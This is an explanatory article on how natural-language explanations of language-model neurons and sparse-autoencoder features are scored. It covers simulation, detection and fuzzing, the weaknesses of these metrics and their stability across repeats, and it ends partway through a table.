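# Scoring natural-language explanations of neurons and features in language models

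## What does an explanation of a neuron claim, and how does simulation scoring grade it?

Automated interpretability means using one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another respond to. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To do so, it turns each token into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Training determines the calculations in those layers, but the numbers come without labels for what they represent. Researchers want those labels, partly for safety. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, points out that a model's outputs may not reveal whether it uses biased shortcuts or engages in deception.

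A typical explanation is a phrase such as "legal terms and court case references". Language models write such phrases fluently whether or not they are true, so the method must also score each explanation against the behaviour of the neuron or feature it describes.

### Neurons and features

A neuron is the simplest part of a language model to explain. It is a single number that a layer computes for each token, and its value on a given token is called its activation. To work out by hand what a neuron responds to, a researcher collects the passages on which its activation is highest and looks for what they have in common. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model that early work focused on, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need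 about 25 years of full-time work to explain them all, and GPT-2 XL is tiny by present standards.

Many neurons also lack a single theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. This overlap does little harm because most concepts are rare, so two that share a neuron, such as Korean text and HTTP requests, seldom appear together.

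Bricken and colleagues also show that a neuron can become polysemantic without any superposition. For example, a model might have a single on/off neuron and see four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is always right on A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on both.

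A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better parts to explain. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of many thousands. If **x** is the list of a layer's activations on one token, the SAE approximates it as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here each **d**ᵢ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the neurons, **b** is a constant offset, and fᵢ(**x**) is the activation of feature i, which is zero or positive. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues split a 512-neuron layer into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features.

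Features tend to be easier to describe than neurons. But they also come without labels, and there can be hundreds of times as many of them, so labelling them by hand is even less realistic. Researchers therefore applied the scoring method that OpenAI had built for neurons to features. Here, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature.

### Precision and recall

To grade an explanation, one first has to decide what it claims. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a strict reading, in which the unit is active on all the inputs that fit the explanation and only on those. Under this reading, an explanation fails if the unit is inactive on an input that fits or active on one that doesn't.

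Suppose someone says the dog next door barks at cyclists. Over a week, 20 cyclists ride past, and the dog barks at 15 of them. It also barks 45 times at other things. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the unit, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Recall is the share of the unit's active inputs that fit the explanation, here 15 out of 60, or 25%. The broader explanation "barks at anything that moves" would raise recall but probably greatly lower precision.

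Even the strict reading can be ambiguous. One of Huang and colleagues' examples, "years between 2000 and 2003", could include or exclude 2003 (they include it). Precision and recall also treat a unit as either on or off, although activations vary in strength. OpenAI's method takes that strength into account.

### Simulation scoring, step by step

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) presented the method, which uses three models. The subject model, GPT-2 XL, contains the neurons to be explained. The explainer writes the explanations, and the simulator tests them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, served as both the explainer and the simulator.

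The first step is to generate an explanation. According to Lee and colleagues, the team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. For a given neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest individual activations and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens with an activation beside each one. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) also give the number of excerpts as five. In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) instead describe the explainer as working from the top 20 of 50,000 examples. Those numbers match a later protocol that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*,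 where GPT-4 also read only five of the 20.

The layout of that list matters for weaker explainers. Interleaving tokens with numbers makes the text about four times as long and hard to follow. Lee and colleagues instead showed the explainer the plain excerpt, followed by a list of its most activating tokens. This raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

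The simulator then receives the explanation and some new text, without any of the neuron's true activations, and predicts a value from 0 to 10 for every token. OpenAI's code calculates each prediction by averaging the possible values, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one. For example, a 10% chance of 0, a 70% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 2 become a prediction of 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues later had to simulate with GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's public interface to GPT-4 did not return these probabilities.

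The last step compares predictions with reality. The score is the Pearson correlation, a standard measure of how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(p_t - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}}$$

In this formula, aₜ is the true activation on token t, pₜ is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average. A score of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship between the predicted and true activations, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative score means that the predictions tend to rise where the true activations fall. The sums run over the tokens of all the test excerpts pooled together. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) notes that OpenAI's released code does this. Pooling helps because the correlation is undefined for any single excerpt in which the neuron stays at zero.

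Suppose a neuron responds to names of weekdays, and GPT-4 explains it slightly too broadly as "days and times of day". On the four tokens "see you Wednesday night", the true activations are (0, 0, 10, 0) and the simulator predicts (0, 0, 8, 4).

- The true values average 2.5, so their deviations from the average are (−2.5, −2.5, 7.5, −2.5), and the squares of these add up to 75.
- The predictions average 3, their deviations are (−3, −3, 5, 1), and the squares add up to 44.
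- Multiplying the deviations pair by pair and adding gives 7.5 + 7.5 + 37.5 − 2.5 = 50.

The score is 50 / √(75 × 44), or about 0.87. If the simulator had swapped its last two predictions and put the 8 on "night", the score would have dropped to 0.17.

Predictions of (0, 0, 2, 1) would also score 0.87. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the score; Chen includes a proof. This is useful because the simulator's 0-to-10 scale has no fixed relation to the neuron's own units. It also means the score depends only on whether the predicted pattern is right, not the predicted level.

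Later papers kept this method. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) has its scorer predict activations from 0 to 10 and computes their Pearson correlation with the actual activations. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same correlation to neurons in models that process both images and text.

### Which excerpts to test on

A random sample of text is often a poor test set because most units are inactive most of the time. If a neuron is active in one excerpt out of a thousand, ten random excerpts have about a 1% chance of including one that activates it. Without such an excerpt, there is no activity to correlate the simulated activations with.

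Bills and colleagues therefore reported scores on a "top-and-random" mixture of five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and five drawn at random. Cunningham and colleagues adopted the same mixture for features. They think random excerpts are better when there are enough of them, but ten excerpts of 64 tokens contain only 640 tokens, too few to catch strong activations of any but the most common features. Atkinson and Feucht add that a polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that covers everything it does, and that testing largely on its strongest excerpts lets researchers check the method as if that problem were already solved.

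The choice of excerpts has a large effect on scores. Both teams found clearly lower scores on random excerpts alone than on top-and-random excerpts. Some of the gap arises because the small samples tend to understate the true correlation for rarely active units. Some also arises because the mixture is an easier test that favours overly broad explanations.

### Checking the score against people and against the model

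When GPT-4 is both explainer and simulator, a high score could mean only that GPT-4 understands its own explanations. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using two different models because an explainer that writes in an uninterpretable code, or misunderstands a concept, might still score well if the simulator shares the code or the misunderstanding. Bills and colleagues asked human raters to compare explanations, and the raters preferred the higher-scoring ones. This makes it unlikely that such a code accounts for the scores in general, but it is weaker evidence against shared misunderstandings, because a plausible mistake may persuade people too.

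They also proposed a second score, which measures the simulated activations by what they do to the subject model. The ablation score replaces the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and checks how much its predictions of the next token change. As Atkinson and Feucht give it,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

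where m(x) stands for the model's normal predictions on text x, m(x, n=s(x)) for its predictions with the simulated activations put in, and m(x, n=μ) for its predictions with the neuron fixed at its average value μ. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities lie, averaged over the tokens of the text, and 𝔼 is the average over texts. If the simulated activations leave the model's output exactly as it was, the score is 1. If they do no better than the constant average, it is 0.

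The ablation score is meant to weight each prediction error by how much it changes the model's output, whereas correlation penalises errors even on tokens where the neuron has little effect. But the simulator still works from a description of when the neuron is active. Even a perfect ablation score would therefore show only that the description predicts activity well where that activity affects the output, not what the effect is.

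Accounts of how much the team used ablation scoring vary. Atkinson and Feucht call it the gold standard among the paper's two methods, but later in the same notes describe it as "proposed but not used". The team did use it, since the paper's list of contributions credits named members with initial and final experiments on ablation scoring. These experiments served to check the correlation score. The team found correlation to be a reasonable proxy and used it for most of the work because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute.

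### What the scores showed in 2023

OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8. OpenAI interpreted a score this high as GPT-4's judgement that the explanation covers most of what the neuron does when it is strongly active. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%. OpenAI said that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Chen recomputed the scores of 400 sampled neurons from the released data and got an average of 0.16.

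Most of the thousand best-scoring neurons lie in the early layers, according to Lee and colleagues, and scores fall with depth. Scores also fall steeply as the subject model gets larger, which OpenAI suggested may be because later layers are harder to explain. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on the most capable models. Larger explainer models helped, but slowly. It also helped to ask GPT-4 to think up possible counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. OpenAI rated GPT-4's explanations below those that people wrote.

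A low score can result from a poor explainer, a poor simulator or a neuron that is hard to explain, and one experiment gives evidence about which is responsible. The team searched for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could explain well. They started each search from a random direction in layer 10 and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. They then kept the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction so that its true activations correlated better with them, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer.

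So GPT-4 can explain and simulate some things in layer 10 well, and the neurons there are at least part of the problem. This is consistent with the case for sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features score higher on average than neurons, although the advantage shrank in later layers. The 0.718 score still warrants some caution, because the procedure tuned the directions on the same score used to grade them, and GPT-2 XL may not use a direction that GPT-4 can easily describe.

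Explanations that all read as reasonable can get very different scores. Among Cunningham and colleagues' first five features from one layer, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

### Limits that OpenAI stated

OpenAI acknowledged that a short phrase may be unable to capture a neuron that represents many things at once or a single concept that people have no word for. According to the list of contributions, the team also noticed early on that explanations were too broad, which is a failure of precision in the terms above.

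The explanations also relate a neuron's activation only to the input text and leave out its effect on the rest of the model. OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. "Active on full stops" would be correct and get the same score in both cases.

The explanations also don't describe the mechanism that makes the neuron active. OpenAI noted that even a high-scoring explanation could do very badly on text unlike the text it was tested on, because explanations of this kind are "simply describing a correlation".

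## How do detection and fuzzing scores work, and what do they change?

In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts a number for every token. This is slow and takes a lot of compute, and some sparse autoencoders have millions of features. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, proposed two scores that need less compute, detection and fuzzing, in which the scorer only answers yes or no. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) refined both scores and compared them with simulation in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

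### An explanation as a yes-or-no classifier

Paulo and colleagues argue for yes-or-no answers because most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, which makes telling active text from inactive text more important than predicting the exact strength. They also argue that a very crude predictor could capture most of the variance in a feature's activations by outputting zero wherever it predicts the feature is inactive, and the feature's average active value everywhere else.

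A short calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a feature is active on a small share p of tokens, and that its activations there have average μ and standard deviation σ. The total variance is pσ² + p(1−p)μ², and a perfect yes-or-no predictor leaves only pσ² of it unexplained. The share it captures is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)\mu^2}{\sigma^2 + (1-p)\mu^2} \approx \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

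If σ is half of μ, the share is 80%, and the predictions would get a simulation score of about 0.89. If σ equals μ, the share is 50%. The argument is therefore strong for features with a typical active strength and weaker for features whose active strength varies widely.

### Detection and fuzzing, step by step

In detection, the scorer gets the explanation and five shuffled excerpts. It labels each excerpt 1 if it predicts that the feature is active anywhere in the text, and 0 if not. Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that do not. They took ten activating excerpts from each tenth of the range from weakest to strongest activation, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

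In fuzzing, every excerpt has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the explanation fits all of them. The marked tokens are ones on which the feature is active in positive examples, and randomly chosen ones in negative examples. The name comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program faulty input to expose its weaknesses.

EleutherAI's original version took both the correctly and the wrongly marked items from text that activates the feature, so they differed only in where the marks were. The scorer did badly at spotting the wrong marks. Neuronpedia, a website for looking up features and their explanations, describes a version that puts the random marks in text that doesn't activate the feature. That test is probably easier, because the scorer can sometimes reject an item on its topic alone.

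Detection does not check which token activates the feature, so an explanation that describes the right kind of text but the wrong word can still get full marks. Fuzzing has the opposite weakness, since it can reward an explanation that identifies the token but not its context. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that is active on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" plainly fits, but only 0.43 on detection, where the scorer missed real cases and accepted unrelated sentences. Linking verbs appear in every kind of text, so the explanation is almost no help in deciding which excerpts to pick.

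Fuzzing is also easier than simulation. The explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A simulator must predict which parts of a URL activate the feature, while a fuzzing scorer only has to recognize that the marked tokens are part of a URL. Because the scores fail in different ways, Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one.

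They also introduced two scores that don't require yes-or-no answers. Surprisal scoring measures how much better a language model predicts an excerpt's text when given the explanation instead of the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the AUROC of that improvement, meaning the chance that it is larger for a random activating excerpt than for a random inactive one. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and each excerpt into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. Its score is the AUROC of that similarity, meaning the chance that a random activating excerpt is closer to the explanation than a random inactive one.

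### Balanced accuracy and the choice of negatives

The usual summary of a detection or fuzzing test is balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

Here P is the number of positives, and TP is how many of them the scorer answers yes to. N is the number of negatives, and TN is how many of them it answers no to. A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5, regardless of the mix of positives and negatives. Plain accuracy would be misleading for EleutherAI's original detection test, which had 50 positives and 20 negatives, because always answering yes would be right 71% of the time.

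EleutherAI uses a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to illustrate the two ways an explanation can fail. The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision. "Stop after don't" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall. Suppose the scorer applies each explanation literally to ten negatives and ten positives, four of which use "won't".

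| Explanation | Negatives containing "stop" | Positives correct | Negatives correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | none | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| "the word stop" | five | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.75 |
| "stop after don't" | none or five | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.8 |

The broad explanation gets a perfect score and beats the narrow one when there is no "stop" among the negatives, but it comes last when there are five. Whether the test penalizes a broad explanation therefore depends on which negatives are chosen.

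Random excerpts make poor negatives in this respect because few of them contain any particular word. EleutherAI called them "a weak signal for precision", and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that such excerpts cannot show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest, as one remedy, drawing negatives from text that activates similar features. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations did not distinguish a feature from closely related ones.

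### Does simulation ignore inactive text?

Paulo and colleagues accurately describe top-and-random sampling, which includes random excerpts, as the standard for simulation. Both of OpenAI's ways of testing used random excerpts, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also records. Because features are so rarely active, about half of a top-and-random test is inactive text. Paulo and colleagues are inaccurate, however, when they write that researchers traditionally run simulation only on activating excerpts and ignore how the explanation handles the rest.

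A fairer criticism is that this inactive text rarely shows when an explanation is too broad. EleutherAI points out that a simulator could predict activity on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) says top-and-random scoring is lenient because it penalises predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high.

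EleutherAI conceded that detection with random negatives has much the same problem. Its advantage is that it uses 200 excerpts instead of ten and covers activations of every strength.

### Cost and agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues estimated what each score would cost for 100,000 features, with 100 excerpts per feature. The estimates for detection, fuzzing and simulation assume the scorer is Llama 70B, an open model from Meta. They also compared each score with human ratings using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two scores rank the same explanations.

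| Score | Estimated cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 or $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

The lower price for simulation applies only if the simulator makes all its predictions in one pass. This requires access to the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which providers of the leading closed models do not release. Without them, the simulator must make its predictions token by token, at the higher price.

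These costs scale with the number of excerpts. A one-pass simulation on the usual ten excerpts would cost about $360, less than detection on 100. Detection therefore tests an explanation on ten times as many excerpts for a similar cost, but it is not necessarily cheaper than simulation as people run it.

The human study was small, covering 81 explanations and 700 excerpts, with at least five excerpts per explanation. Raters judged how well the explanation fitted each excerpt on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". With 81 explanations, a measured correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.45 to 0.7, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be chance. The ratings can also miss overly broad explanations, as tests with random negatives can, because an explanation can fit every excerpt a rater sees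 and also fit much text on which the feature is inactive.

On a larger set of 800 explanations, fuzzing scores correlated more strongly with simulation scores (Spearman correlation of 0.75) than detection scores did (0.44). Paulo and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity of features, which makes simulation mostly a task of identifying the active tokens, as fuzzing is.

### Explanations written from the strongest excerpts

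Testing explanations across the whole range of activations revealed a problem with the earlier practice of writing them from top excerpts alone. On more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues compared this approach, which OpenAI had used, with showing the explainer excerpts from the whole range. Explanations written from top excerpts alone were better at rejecting inactive text but did worse on weaker activations.

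One feature responds to "buffer" and related words. The explainer, when shown only the top excerpts, described the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects. It also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy when given excerpts from the whole activation range. The wider explanation scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74, a difference that testing on top excerpts alone would have hidden.

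Wider sampling can also make an explanation worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explainer wrote a vague description of prepositions and articles, apparently because the excerpts were more varied. That description scored 0.54 on detection, barely above chance, while the explanation written from top excerpts scored 0.89. Across all the features, median scores were slightly higher with random sampling than with top excerpts, at 0.76 versus 0.73 for fuzzing and 0.74 versus 0.72 for detection.

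The new scores also changed how models compare with people as explainers. OpenAI had rated GPT-4's explanations below human ones, but Paulo and colleagues found median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for explanations by Llama 70B and 0.75 for those by a person, who explained 100 features. The person still did better on simulation, by 0.36 to 0.29. Sparse autoencoder features again scored higher than neurons, with median detection scores in Gemma 2 9B of 0.74 for features and 0.59 for neurons, even when the team counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token.

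### How researchers use the scores now

EleutherAI maintains delphi, an open-source library for writing and scoring explanations. The example run in its documentation records activations over ten million tokens, has Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features, and scores the results by detection. Users can also choose harder negatives, which are inactive excerpts similar in meaning to the activating ones. Delphi then also shows the explainer some of these, which makes it less likely to write an explanation that fits both kinds of excerpt. Neuronpedia's fuzzing score uses 100 activating and 100 inactive excerpts and reports balanced accuracy.

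*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes a variant of detection. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini judges 14 excerpts: the two with the highest activations, two drawn with a preference for stronger activations, and ten random ones. The score is plain accuracy, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). If all ten random excerpts are inactive, a judge that answers no to everything scores 0.71. A judge that identifies two of the four active excerpts and makes no other mistakes scores 0.86, though its balanced accuracy is 0.75. A score of 0.8 on SAEBench is therefore much less impressive than 0.8 on Neuronpedia.

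Many papers on sparse autoencoders, including *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), now report a score of this kind alongside other measures. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one to check that their new training method did not make features harder to interpret. They scored 128 features per autoencoder on 15 excerpts each, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and report that its answers matched human ones 97.3% of the time. *DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage rather than adding one word at a time. Its scoring prompt includes an instruction not to be "overly specific" in reading the explanation, which probably leads to more yes answers.

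A single accuracy figure does not show which kind of mistake the explanations make. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features that are active mainly in one language. Their median scores were 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, similar to those of Paulo and colleagues. But precision averaged 0.85 and recall only 0.64, so the explanations missed about a third of the positives. Two explanations they print for English-specific features do not mention English.

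The scores are less useful for choosing between sparse autoencoder designs. Karvonen and colleagues note that the scores often fail to distinguish one design from another. Even when they do, the cause may be unclear. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores mix the quality of the explanations with how interpretable the features are.

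## Can an explanation score well without being good?

An explanation that is far too broad can get a perfect detection score if none of the negative examples fit it. Many other metrics have a similar weakness. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, and only five reliably gave a lower score when the team made a correct explanation too broad or too narrow.

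### Metrics that favour broad explanations

One example is a neuron in an image model that is active only on pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" is the right explanation, "dog" and "cat" are too narrow, and "animal" is too broad. However, "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision. Intersection over union (IoU) is higher for "pet" than for the other three. It is the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

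"Pet" also has the highest balanced accuracy on these six images. But half of them activate the neuron, and real units are active far less often. Suppose the test set also has 5,994 pictures of furniture, which fit none of the explanations and leave the neuron inactive.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | IoU | Balanced accuracy, 6 images | Balanced accuracy, 6,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
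| "dog" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "cat" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9997 |

"Animal" is still wrong about half the images that fit it, but its balanced accuracy is now almost perfect because its three mistakes are a tiny share of the 5,997 negatives. Plain accuracy is even less useful because it is over 0.999 for all four explanations. The furniture images don't affect precision, recall or IoU.

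Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two general tests. Both start from a list of the inputs that fit a correct explanation. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the inputs from that list, and the extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the tests on real units from image and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly and are active on between one in 10,000 and half of the inputs. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases in every test.

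Five metrics passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the curve that plots precision against recall). Plain accuracy, which SAEBench reports, failed both. Balanced accuracy and AUROC, the usual summaries for detection and fuzzing, failed the extra-labels test. On real units, extra labels lowered balanced accuracy in only 54% of cases and AUROC in 59%.

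Balanced accuracy can stay high for an overly broad explanation when the unit is rarely active. If a unit is active on a share γ of inputs, doubling the number of inputs that a perfect explanation labels as active lowers balanced accuracy by γ / (2(1 − γ)), or about 0.0005 for a unit active on one input in 1,000. The same change lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5, however rare the unit is.

Simulation scoring uses a sound formula, Pearson correlation, but top-and-random sampling causes problems. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed the correlation on 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones, the score fell in only 60% of the extra-labels cases on real units, compared with over 99% under uniform sampling. A sample of 25 random inputs rarely includes one that fits the explanation but leaves the unit inactive.

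For the same reason, switching detection from balanced accuracy to F1 would not help much while the negatives are a small random sample. Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can keep oversampling active inputs if they correct the score, for example by giving each random excerpt more weight. But with few random excerpts, the corrected score would be very noisy, so using harder negatives is probably more practical.

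The team repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories instead of randomly added labels and got essentially the same results. This matters because real explanations may not go wrong by adding or losing labels at random. The team also checked how well each metric separates right from wrong explanations for neurons whose concept is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation did best at 0.88, while balanced accuracy scored 0.80 and correlation with top-and-random sampling scored 0.66. Hidden neurons may behave differently. The team treats passing its tests as a minimum requirement for a metric.

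Known answers also let researchers check the explainer. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built over 2,000 functions for language models to investigate and describe. Some imitate a neuron by giving high values to words about one subject, such as road transport. GPT-4 did best, but failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. To grade a description, a second model picks which of three examples matches it. On functions that edit strings of text, GPT-4's descriptions passed this test 82% of the time, but the code it wrote for the same functions succeeded only 23% of the time. Code is a harder test because its output must match exactly, but Schwettmann and colleagues also acknowledge that vague or slightly wrong descriptions can pass the three-way choice. The two wrong examples come from randomly chosen functions of the same type, so they have much the same weakness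 as random negatives.

### Test items that a simple rule can answer

A good metric is of little use if the format of the test items reveals the answers. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each run had 20 active excerpts and five inactive ones. Neuronpedia had cut the active excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation fell on the ninth token in 91% of them. Fuzzing nearly always marks that token, but it almost never marks the ninth token of an inactive excerpt.

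Chen therefore tried a rule that answers yes whenever the middle token has a mark, without using the explanation or the text. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

Neuronpedia does not store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in inactive excerpts were in random positions instead, the rule would average 0.880 and beat the language models in only slightly more than half of the runs. A rule that uses only the number of marks, and so does not depend on their positions, reached 0.969, because the inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and the active ones 1.9.

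Changing the format has not removed the problem. In newer Neuronpedia runs on Gemma 2 2B, the strongest activation can be anywhere in the excerpt, and the middle-token rule scores only 0.552. But a rule that counts marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, although this comparison covers just 27 runs on 12 features. EleutherAI's delphi library always marks the same position in inactive excerpts, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Chen also found that delphi used 50 active excerpts for testing, 10 of which it had already shown the explainer. Detection excerpts have no marks, so rules based on marks cannot be used on them.

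Simulation data allows a different shortcut. OpenAI's released files list each neuron's five most activating excerpts before the random ones. Chen took 400 neurons and predicted activity on every token of the first five excerpts and none on the rest. This scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, and Chen came up with the rule after seeing the data, so the result isn't evidence that GPT-4 used a shortcut. But it means a simulator could beat GPT-4's average just by identifying the active excerpts, without distinguishing which tokens in them activate the neuron.

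It is less clear that these shortcuts have led anyone to wrong conclusions. On a smaller set of 50 features, Chen looked at the fuzzing items where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Each language model had only 16 such items and got 14 or 15 right, so the models do not seem to have relied on that rule. They did somewhat better on features where counting marks works well, which could mean that they use the number of marks or that those features are easier.

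Chen also checked whether the format changes which features score best. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among preset answers, simulated 49 features on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts and on new 64-token excerpts cut at random positions. The average score fell from 0.478 on the centred excerpts to 0.331 on the random ones, but the features ranked similarly (Spearman correlation 0.73). Chen's preplanned analysis did not show that centring changed the ranking, but it could have missed a moderate effect. On artificial data, it gave a positive result only when centring influenced the scores more than the features did.

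The new excerpts also give the best evidence that simulation scores can reflect the explanation. Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen swapped the explanations between features, and the best rule based on a fixed position scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with swapped ones. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without the explanation. For fuzzing, Chen proposes copying the pattern of marks from active excerpts to inactive ones, but has not yet tested this.

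### Scores that change when the test is repeated

A score should also stay roughly the same when someone repeats the test with different but equally reasonable choices. For *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in July 2026, researchers at ETH Zürich scored features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using between 100 and 267 features in each condition. They varied the collection of text, the random draw of active excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

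$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here σ²between is the variance from stable differences between features, and σ²within is the variance in a single feature's score across repeats. If one feature always scores 0.9 and another always scores 0.6, the ICC is 1. If they swap scores on the second run, there is no stable difference between them, and the estimate is zero or below. By convention, values above 0.75 are good and values below 0.5 are poor. The table gives the result for Pythia first, then Apertus.

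| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
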